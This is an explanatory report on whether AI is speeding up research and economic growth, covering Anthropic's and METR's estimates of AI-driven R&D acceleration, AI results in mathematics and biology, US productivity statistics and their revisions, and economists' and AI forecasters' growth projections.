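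The share of tasks that AI cannot do differs greatly between fields. A mathematician needs little besides thought, so AI could take over almost the whole process. A drug company has to wait while patients in a trial recover or get worse, and better analysis does not speed up either outcome.

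## Is AI already speeding up research?

AI is probably speeding up AI research, and AI companies say it has begun to solve famous problems in mathematics. There is much less evidence of a speedup in biology, medicine and other fields that depend on physical experiments. Faster research could turn a one-off rise in productivity into faster growth by continually supplying new tasks to automate and cheaper ways to automate them.

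People often confuse three measures of AI's effect on research: the share of the work that AI does, the speed of single tasks, and the resulting rate of progress. Suppose AI writes 80 percent of a battery laboratory's software and cuts the analysis of each test from a week to a day. If every test still takes three months of charging and discharging, the laboratory will find better batteries only slightly sooner. Lasting growth depends on the rate of progress, but companies publish more figures about the other two measures because they are easier to measure.

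### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI. At AL0, the lowest level, AI plays no part. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI finds a problem, works out and tests a solution, and puts it to use without human involvement.

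Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Anthropic's own figures. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it reached level AL5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Lenient rating would inflate the 26 percent, but it alone would not explain so large a rise in six months.

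Even an accurate figure for the share of work done by AI is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would run about 1.35 times as fast. If people spent as long supervising the AI as they used to spend doing that work themselves, projects would not run any faster.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. As Claude wrote more, human review became the constraint there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Ordinary software firms have run into the same constraint.

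### Can AI finish research without help?

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. This claim, too, relies on the company's own measurements. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

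In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results for tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Its models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row, each with that chance of success, the models would complete it unaided only about 22 percent of the time.

Naam compares these results with benchmarks. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models could do research tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 percent reliability. A rule of thumb based on general test scores suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those models, should manage tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. Naam acknowledges that some gap is to be expected because the tasks differ. July's results were similar to the average for the whole period. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks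 and forecasts suggest.

These data are strong evidence against full autonomy but weaker evidence about speed. If an AI system works for six hours and a researcher corrects it for ten minutes, OpenAI counts an intervention, but the researcher has saved most of a day. Researchers may also give better models harder problems, which would hold down the success rate.

An AI agent can complete every practical step of a research project without producing research that experts accept, and tests of engineering skill would not reveal this failure. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to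 establish a failure rate.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report more successful cases. An automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. In another case, AI systems working alone found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, expects AI to take over most AI research within a few years.

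### From faster tasks to faster progress

The most direct estimate of the rate of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The assessment includes models Anthropic has not released. The table compares METR's main results with Anthropic's index.

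| Measure | Finding at Anthropic | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work | Claude leads 26% of AI R&D | Anthropic, with ratings by Claude |
| Speed of work | Users of the best internal model say they are about 12 times as productive | Employees' own estimates |
| Rate of progress | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's test scores |

The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. The figure is double what employees reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. People are bad at judging such gains. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May 2026 and concluded that the answers provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were crude and respondents had no reliable way to judge their own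 speed-up.

Even if employees were right about a 12-fold gain in productivity, research might speed up much less. Suppose half of a project's time is spent thinking and programming, and the other half waiting for computers to finish experiments. Making the first half 12 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.85 times as fast. Employees may also use AI for extra work that wasn't worth doing before, such as a tidier chart or a fifth version of a test, which raises their output without speeding up progress much.

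Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training computing power did not cause this acceleration. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80 percent.

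That guess helps explain why Anthropic was more cautious in September, when its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would raise progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation for the ends of METR's interval gives 1.4 and 2.4, so a doubling due to AI is possible but not established. The system card's own estimate was at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

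Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

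### How far to trust the doubling

Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

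KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic could benefit from either a high or a low figure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress. But a high figure could also oblige it to take stricter precautions under its safety policy, and its public report in August gave the impression of a lower figure.

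The index measures well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest to train AI to do. Scores could therefore rise faster even if AI kept improving at messier work at the old pace. The estimated speed-up also depends heavily on the date at which a researcher splits the trend. When Anthropic fitted a similar trend earlier in 2026, it got either 1.9 or 4.3, depending on which model's release it treated as the turning point. The data now include more models, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is still wide.

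Naam argued in September that there was no sign yet of an acceleration in AI progress. Thezvi thinks the public data was consistent with this, since publicly released models show a jump with Claude Mythos but otherwise a steady trend. The case for a lasting change depends on the unreleased models that METR could see. If Naam is right about the public trend and METR is right about the internal one, the two trends should converge as Anthropic releases those models or their successors. If the public trend is still steady a year from now, METR's estimate will look too high.

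There is less evidence that the rate is still rising. The estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9 in METR's assessment, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Employees reported that their productivity had doubled within months, which suggests that the effect is growing, but these reports are the weakest evidence in the assessment. The data therefore support something like path B for AI capability at one company, and do not yet establish path C. Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues put it much closer to that threshold.

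According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI has advanced faster but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is compatible with METR's finding, because Anthropic may have moved faster by using AI to make its research more productive, even as the remaining problems became harder.

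### Why mathematics moved first

AI can learn mathematics under nearly ideal conditions. A computer can generate endless practice problems, check many answers without error and try again within seconds, without other equipment or human help. Naam calls such fields highly verifiable and gives chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming as examples. He expects AI to far surpass people in these fields, even if it does not in others.

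OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an AI system had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, says the system took 88 hours and notes that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023.

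In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when there is a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended problem and decide whether the result is important. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed that, with Claude's help, he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the proof as unverified.

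A burst of solved problems could still be a one-off gain. Mathematicians have accumulated open questions over centuries, and some were probably within reach of anyone with enough patience and broad knowledge of neighbouring fields. Patel says current AI is particularly good at solving such problems, which he describes as picking low-hanging fruit. If AI solved most of these accessible problems in two years, the rate of new results would rise sharply and then fall. It would stay high only if AI became able to solve much harder problems or to raise new ones worth solving.

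Patel believes AI research is similar enough to mathematics that it will see the same sudden improvement. The comparison works well for small software changes, which an agent can test within minutes. It is weaker for the largest advances, because training a leading AI system can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments, but it is uncertain how well the results carry over to the largest systems.

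### Fields that wait on experiments

In biology, AI has to learn from slower, costlier and less reliable feedback. Cell cultures take days to grow, and contamination can produce wrong results. Chan and colleagues therefore think that even broadly superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and getting regulatory approval would still take time.

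Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, with three years spent choosing a molecule and nine on laboratory tests, clinical trials and approval. If AI cut the first stage to three months, the whole process would still take 9.25 years, making it only 1.3 times as fast. A company could start more projects at once, but only if it also had more laboratories, doctors and patients for the trials.

AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. If one candidate in ten succeeds in trials today and AI raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs without running any faster. A large effect in medicine could therefore appear first as fewer failures, but confirming it would take years because the candidates would still have to go through trials.

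A dispute over an enzyme discovery shows how hard it can be to measure AI's contribution. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group was about to reach the same result, Claude brought the discovery forward by perhaps a few months. If the group had been stuck, the gain could have been years. Either case adds one discovery to a list of AI's achievements, but the second implies that AI sped up the research much more.

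Tests of scientific skill also cannot show whether AI is speeding up research. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for AI agents, compared with 24.7 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5, according to R&D World. The increase is far larger than the margin of error. But the test covers only tasks that someone had already defined and knew how to grade, so it does not measure the separate skill of choosing a question worth years of laboratory work.

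### What would count as faster discovery

One way to test whether AI is speeding up research is to measure progress toward goals whose value does not depend on how many people publish about them. Counting papers or programs is not enough, because AI makes papers easier to write, and a laboratory can produce ten times as many programs and learn nothing new from most of them. In mathematics, researchers could count how many problems are solved from a list that experts had ranked by importance before AI began to solve them. In AI research, they could measure the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. In medicine, they could count treatments that succeed in their final trials, and in energy they could track the cost of storing a unit of electricity.

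The measure also has to account for the resources that go into research. If a company triples its spending and makes twice as many discoveries a year, each dollar produces a third fewer discoveries. Growth would then depend on spending that cannot keep tripling. The evidence for an acceleration would be stronger if the rate of discovery rose while budgets, staff and computing power grew no faster than before. METR's assessment provides some of this evidence, since it rules out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but it covers one company for about a year.

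To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare work done with and without it. The Decoder reports that METR would like to see a controlled experiment in which the same researchers do both. Companies would find this hard to organise, and their staff might refuse to give up the tools. The experiment would also measure AI's effect on single projects better than its effect on long-run progress, because ideas from one project help the next.

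Companies could publish more useful figures without waiting for an experiment. Tadepalli points out that leading AI developers report different statistics and have no agreed measure. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast software efficiency is rising inside the labs, how companies divide their research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports and having independent auditors receive them.

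The most convincing sign that AI has brought more than a first rush of results would be important discoveries continuing at the new pace after most researchers have adopted it, including in fields where the easy problems have already been solved.

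## Can productivity statistics tell a temporary rise from an acceleration?

Productivity statistics probably cannot distinguish a temporary rise from an acceleration within the first ten years. American labour productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous decade, but a one-off gain, a lasting rise in growth and the early years of an acceleration could all produce figures like these. Statisticians also revise the figures, sometimes enough to turn a strong quarter into a weak one. The difference may appear sooner in data from industries that adopted AI early than in the national average.

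### The latest figures

American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released on 5 November. Output rose at a rate of 3.7 percent while hours worked barely changed (Tribune, 2026). The figures cover nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. Productivity rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

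Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The faster growth has left output per hour about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old pace. A one-off gain of 5 percent spread over seven years would have had the same effect. The recent rate is also close to the average since 1947, which is 2.1 percent a year according to the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

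ChatGPT appeared three years into the current period, so generative AI cannot explain the early part of the rise. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most of the pickup predates generative AI. They find that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small, but think it will probably become large and persistent. The Greek business site newmoney lists other possible causes, including digital records, remote work and low unemployment, which gives employers a reason to manage with fewer people.

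The same BLS release put labour's share of output at 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. A falling labour share is what one would expect if machines were replacing workers, but it can also fall because prices rise faster than pay:

growth of labour share ≈ growth of hourly pay − growth of productivity − growth of businesses' prices

According to figures published in August, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while productivity rose at 1.4 percent and prices at 7.0 percent. The labour share therefore fell at an annual rate of about 5.7 percent, or 1.4 percent over the quarter. This matches the published levels of the labour share, which were 53.7 percent for the first quarter, as reported by Quartz (2026), and 52.9 percent for the second, as first published by the BLS. Rising prices contributed five times as much to the fall as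 rising productivity.

### Why one quarter proves little

An annual rate of 3.6 percent means that output per hour rose by about 0.9 percent in three months. If the BLS overestimated output by 0.25 percent, the true annual rate would be about 2.6 percent. Klein (2026) points out in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that the productivity calculation combines separate data on spending, incomes, prices and hours worked, all of which contain errors.

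Recent revisions have been about that large.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate of annualised growth | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% (March) | 1.6% (August) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3% (June) | 0.8% (August) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% (August) | 2.1% (November) |

The third-quarter figure could change just as much. Productivity growth also varies widely between quarters, even after revision. In the August data, it was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent two quarters later. American technology is very unlikely to have advanced six times as fast in one quarter as in the other.

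### Did productivity take off in 2025?

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the Financial Times that the gains from AI had become visible. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its 1.4 percent average over the previous decade. He believed the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase" (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

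His evidence was that output had grown quickly while employment had barely grown, which implies that productivity had risen. The BLS had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and GDP appeared to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter.

The official figure for 2025 is lower than his estimate. The BLS put it at 2.1 percent in August and raised it to 2.3 percent in November, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a report in the Polish financial daily Parkiet. The November revision also put growth in 2024 at 3.2 percent. Productivity growth in 2025 was therefore well above its recent average, but lower than in 2024, the year before the supposed take-off.

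The gap between Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7 percent and the official annual figure of 2.3 percent may be partly due to the choice of dates. The official figure compares the average for all of 2025 with the average for all of 2024. Between the fourth quarters of those years, productivity grew 2.8 percent, according to the March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which is close to Brynjolfsson's estimate. The fourth quarter looked weaker in later data, and by August the BLS estimated that business output had grown at a rate of only 1.3 percent in that quarter.

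Critics questioned whether AI had caused the rise. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* suggests that much of the GDP growth could have come from building AI infrastructure rather than using AI. This is a good objection to using GDP growth as evidence, but it does not fully explain higher productivity. Building data centres adds hours worked as well as output, so it raises output per hour only if it produces more value per hour than the rest of the economy.

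Weak hiring could have several causes besides AI. Technology companies, for example, hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut staff. A company that dismisses people it did not need raises its output per hour once, whether or not it uses AI. The downward revision of 403,000 jobs would also raise estimated productivity growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because the United States has about 160 million payroll jobs.

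Some of the workers missing from the benchmark data may still have been employed. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that many companies include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to the BLS but leave them out of state unemployment insurance reports. Benchmark data that exclude these workers can lead the BLS to count too few hours, which makes productivity look higher than it is.

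Brynjolfsson himself cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. He has a commercial interest in AI adoption because he co-founded Workhelix, which helps companies introduce AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the national data on employment, productivity or inflation. The later revisions support an intermediate view, that productivity grew faster than in the 2010s but 2025 was not a turning point.

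### The J-curve

The "harvest phase" is the second half of what Brynjolfsson calls the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a major new technology has to redesign its work and retrain its staff. Statisticians count the hours this takes but mostly do not count the new routines as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, then rises once the new routines help the company produce more, so its graph over time looks like a J.

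Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning how the company handles orders. Output falls to $9 million, and since total hours have not changed, measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The following year, all 100 do their usual jobs and the new system makes them 15 percent more productive, so output reaches $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent that year, although it is only 15 percent higher than before the redesign, and it does not grow the year after.

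The harvest in this example is a one-off gain (path A), and growth during it looks stronger than it should because it starts from an artificially low level. If Brynjolfsson is right that a harvest began in 2025, that alone wouldn't be a reason to expect faster growth in 2035. Growth would stay higher only if companies kept finding new ways to reorganise that were as valuable as the first.

The distortion also depends on changes in the amount of reorganising. If ten employees were always redesigning something, measured output would always be too low, but its growth rate would be about right. The J-curve therefore distorts measured growth most when many companies start or finish reorganising at about the same time.

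The national figures show no obvious dip before the gains the theory predicts. Productivity grew by 3.2 percent in 2024, when companies should still have been investing heavily in new routines. Other causes of growth could have hidden a dip, or too few companies may have been reorganising at once for one to show. This makes the theory hard to test with national data, because weak growth could be a sign of investment and strong growth could be its result. A better test would track how many hours companies spend on reorganisation and training, then check whether productivity rises most at the companies that spent the most hours.

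### What the San Francisco Fed's model found

*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, San Francisco Fed, May 2026) uses a regime-switching model to look for a change in the trend. The model divides history into long periods, or regimes, of high or low average growth. Growth varies from quarter to quarter within each regime, and the economy occasionally switches between regimes.

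The model has to judge which regime better explains the recent figures. The basic rule for one new figure is:

new odds of high growth = old odds × (likelihood of the figure under high growth / its likelihood under low growth)

Suppose growth averages 3 percent in the high regime and 1.5 percent in the low one, with quarterly figures typically about 2.5 points above or below the average. These numbers are illustrative, but the spread is close to the actual spread between early 2025 and mid-2026. Someone who considers the two regimes equally likely and then sees one quarter of 3.6 percent growth should raise the probability of the high regime to only 58 percent. After eight quarters averaging 3.6 percent, the probability would be 93 percent.

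In the same calculation, a data revision can change whether the probability rises or falls. The first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025, 2.8 percent, would have raised the probability from 50 to 53 percent, but the later estimate of 1.6 percent would have lowered it to 46 percent.

With data to the end of 2025, the model's estimated probability of a high-growth regime was about 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP. Abdelrahman and Foerster conclude that neither measure provides strong evidence of a new era, but they are cautiously optimistic because the data from the mid-1990s looked similar.

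When the model was rerun using only data up to 1997, the probability of high growth was rising on both measures, and more on labour productivity than on TFP. Neither result was conclusive, even though the computer surge was already under way. The test was also easier than making the judgement in 1997 would have been, because it used figures that statisticians had since revised.

People at the time had even less evidence. Daly notes that data released in 1995 and 1996 showed no rise in productivity growth, but later revisions showed that the rise had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official figures because they did not fit the surge in spending on computers. He looked at detailed data and asked executives about their companies. They gave examples such as manufacturers using computer-aided design to reduce waste.

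Greenspan's success shows that evidence from companies can appear before the national figures change. But the 1990s are a favourable example because we now know that the surge was real. A fairer test would be to take every period with similar early data, including those in which productivity growth soon faded, and count how often a surge followed.

The model estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period. Even a probability near 100 percent would not show that growth had risen permanently, because such periods can end, as the computer surge did in about 2004. The model would also be poor at detecting an acceleration, because it has only a high and a low regime and would classify both 3 percent and 6 percent growth as high.

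### What the gap between the two measures means

Labour productivity has been rising faster than TFP since about 2022 because of capital deepening, which Abdelrahman and Foerster link to software and computing capacity. Under the growth formula from the first section, if labour productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year, TFP grows by 1 percent and capital's share of income is one third, then capital per hour worked must be growing by 4.5 percent a year.

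Slow hiring also raises labour productivity growth. If the capital stock grows by 3 percent a year, capital per hour grows by 2 percent when hours rise by 1 percent, and by 3 percent when hours are flat. Flat hours therefore add about a third of a percentage point to labour productivity growth, even if companies invest no more than before.

Capital deepening normally runs into diminishing returns, so the gap between labour productivity growth and TFP growth suggests part of the recent growth is temporary. But labour productivity also moved ahead of TFP in the late 1990s, before the full gains appeared. And if companies are now spending many hours on reorganisation, TFP is higher than it appears, because the statistics count those hours but mostly leave out what they produce.

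Low TFP growth would not rule out explosive growth either. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest case, technology does not improve and growth comes entirely from buying more AI workers, which the accounts would record as capital. Rapid growth in capital per hour could therefore reflect either an ordinary investment boom or the start of explosive growth. The difference is whether each extra dollar of capital keeps adding as much output as the last.

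### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus proposes tests for an approaching singularity, a point after which improvements in computing make growth rise sharply. He argues that the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. Growth speeds up as computing gets cheaper only if the elasticity of substitution between information technology and those inputs is above one.

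The elasticity affects who receives the income, which is why capital's share is one of the tests. In a standard model, with σ as the elasticity between capital and labour:

capital income / labour income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)

Effective capital counts both the number of machines and how good they are. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation by Nordhaus in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year. Growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up, because capital's share of income gradually rises. At that elasticity, doubling effective capital per worker raises capital's share from 33 to about 36 percent. If σ were 0.8, the same doubling would lower the share to about 30 percent.

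Nordhaus also examined whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on products that are rapidly getting cheaper, which would make fast-improving industries a growing share of the economy. He compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. When a product became relatively cheaper, its share of spending usually fell, because people didn't buy enough extra to offset the lower price.

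The table gives four of the production-side tests. The results come from the summary in Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*. The last column is a rough comparison with current figures, not a repeat of Nordhaus's calculations.

| Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | No | Above the 2007–19 average, but lower in 2025 than in 2024 |
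| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, modestly | Labour's share is at a record low |
| Investment goods get cheaper relative to wages, at an increasing pace | No | Prices of memory chips and software have risen |
| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | No | Unclear, though data-centre investment has surged |

By different accounts, Nordhaus ran six or seven tests in the paper, two of which pointed towards a singularity. He concluded that it was "not near". The journal version appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT.

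The current figures do not clearly overturn his conclusion. The strongest sign of an approaching singularity is labour's record low share, but price increases explain most of its fall in the second quarter of 2026. Computing equipment should also become cheaper before a singularity, whereas Carollo and colleagues report that data centre construction has pushed up the prices of components such as memory chips. This component shortage may end once manufacturers build more factories.

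The tests could also miss an acceleration in its early years. In Nordhaus's simulation, the capital share changes slowly and growth is barely above normal at first. Jones and Tonetti's three endings stay indistinguishable for about 75 years. A failed test is good evidence that growth is not exploding now, but weak evidence about what will happen after AI takes over more tasks. A rising capital share doesn't prove that growth is accelerating either, since it could come from stronger corporate pricing power or from automation that later stops.

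### Which signs would come first?

Quarterly productivity growth varies so much that a change in the national average takes years to detect. With the same spread of 2.5 points, it would take a little over six years of data to show with reasonable confidence that average growth had risen from 2 to 3 percent. If the gain is a one-off (path A), the extra growth ends after ten years, and it would take about another six years to confirm that growth had fallen back to 2 percent. It would therefore take about 16 years from the start to tell path A from a lasting rise (path B) using the national average alone.

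An acceleration would be easier to recognise once it was well under way. On path C, growth averages about 4.8 percent between years ten and fifteen, compared with 3 percent on path B. Those five years of data would be enough to tell the two paths apart.

A faster approach is to compare industries at different stages of adoption. If the gains are one-off, an industry's extra growth depends on how quickly its use of AI is increasing:

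extra growth = gain from using AI × yearly increase in the share of work done with AI

Suppose AI makes the work it is used for 20 percent more productive. If the insurance industry raises the share of its work done with AI from 10 to 20 percent in a year, its productivity rises by about 2 percent. If the software industry goes from 60 to 61 percent, its productivity rises by only about 0.2 percent, even though it uses AI far more. If the software industry's productivity keeps growing unusually fast after its use of AI has levelled off, AI must be bringing further gains, as on paths B and C.

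The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in this sector, which includes software and online services, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. A one-off gain and a lasting rise in growth would both produce this pattern while adoption is under way. Job cuts after the pandemic may also have contributed, but they cannot raise productivity forever. If the sector's productivity growth remains high for several years after both the cuts and the rise in AI use have ended, a one-off gain will become a much less likely explanation.

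Researchers would first need better data on how much each industry uses AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* notes that the American national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so researchers have to estimate its effects indirectly. In the main estimate, AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust when the analysis assumes a different date for when AI became widespread. Regular surveys of hours worked with AI, published by industry alongside output, would remove much of that uncertainty.

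## What growth do economists, AI forecasters and markets expect?

Most economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly. In a survey that ended in February 2026, the median economist forecast that American GDP would grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, close to its recent pace. The median AI expert forecast 3 percent. A few researchers think growth of 30 percent a year is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century. Long-term interest rates don't suggest that investors expect growth anywhere near that fast, though rates are only a rough measure of expected growth.

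These expectations matter because central banks and investors have to act long before national statistics can distinguish a one-off gain from a lasting rise in growth, which may take about 16 years.

### The main forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) modelled the world economy and climate in two scenarios, one where AI matters about as much as computers did and one where it matters as much as the Industrial Revolution. The scenarios are meant as lower and upper bounds, not predictions.

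| Forecast | Horizon | Growth, or boost to growth | AI assumed | Does the effect fade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2025) | 10 years | +0.07 points a year (TFP) | Affects tasks worth about 5% of GDP | Fades |
| Arnon, Penn Wharton (2025) | To 2075 | +0.2 points at the peak in 2032 (TFP) | Labour savings rise from 25% to 40% | Nearly all fades |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 10 years | +0.68 points a year (TFP) | Can help with 60% of tasks | Fades |
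| OECD (2025) | 10 years | +0.4 to 1.3 points a year (labour productivity) | Helps most in exposed industries | Covers only ten years |
| Economists, Karger and colleagues | 2045–49 | 2.5% a year (US GDP) | Whatever each expects | Lasts to 2050 |
| AI experts, Karger and colleagues | 2045–49 | 3.0% a year (US GDP) | Whatever each expects | Lasts to 2050 |
| Ye and colleagues | 2100 | 2.1% or 4.1% a year (per person) | Like computers, or like the Industrial Revolution | Lasts |
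| Jones and Tonetti (2026) | 2075, or 2040 | 2.5%, or nearly 10% a year (per person) | Old pattern of automation, or all machines improve like computers | Compounds |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) | This century | About even odds of more than 30% a year (world output) | AGI | Compounds |
| Bayesian Investor (2026) | 2040 | At least 30% a year | General AI, and capable robots by about 2030 | Compounds |

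The first four rows give the boost from AI, and the others give total growth. Official forecasts provide a baseline. Of nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, eight put American GDP growth in 2025–29 at between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year, and the White House budget office put it at 2.8 percent. Only two of the nine extend to the late 2040s, and they put growth at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent is about a percentage point above these two, though AI may not account for the whole difference.

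Higher output also brings climate costs. In the model by Ye and colleagues, these offset about a fifth of AI's economic benefits in the computer-like future and a quarter in the other, if governments do little to cut emissions.

### Do economists expect the boost to fade?

Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts under three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI and robots outperform people on most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

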